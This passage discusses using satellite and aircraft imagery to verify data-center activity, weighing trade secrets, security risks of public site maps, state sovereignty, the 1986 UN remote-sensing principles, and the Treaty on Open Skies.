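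Competitors and investors already buy overhead images of data centers, so withholding them from inspectors would do little to protect the trade secrets companies may worry about, such as how fast they are expanding. A stronger objection is that a detailed public map of substations and cooling plants could help someone plan an attack. A verification body could reduce this danger by keeping its detailed analysis confidential and publishing only whether a site complied, but outsiders would then find it harder to check its work.

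Governments may also regard foreign observation as a violation of their sovereignty. International law gives them control of the airspace above their territory but not of outer space. In United Nations negotiations, some states wanted a right to approve satellite images of their land in advance. The principles the General Assembly adopted in 1986 did not include that right, but they entitled an observed state to obtain the data at a reasonable cost.

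Aircraft need a state's consent to fly over it, and the Treaty on Open Skies shows how states can give it. Since 2002, the treaty has allowed unarmed observation flights with representatives of the observed state on board, and all members can obtain the images. It permits thermal cameras with a resolution of 50 centimetres, compared with 3.5 metres for HotSat-2, which is fine enough to separate neighboring chillers. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so such agreements need lasting political support. States that accepted similar flights over data centers would get better evidence than satellites provide, and rival states would have access to the same images.
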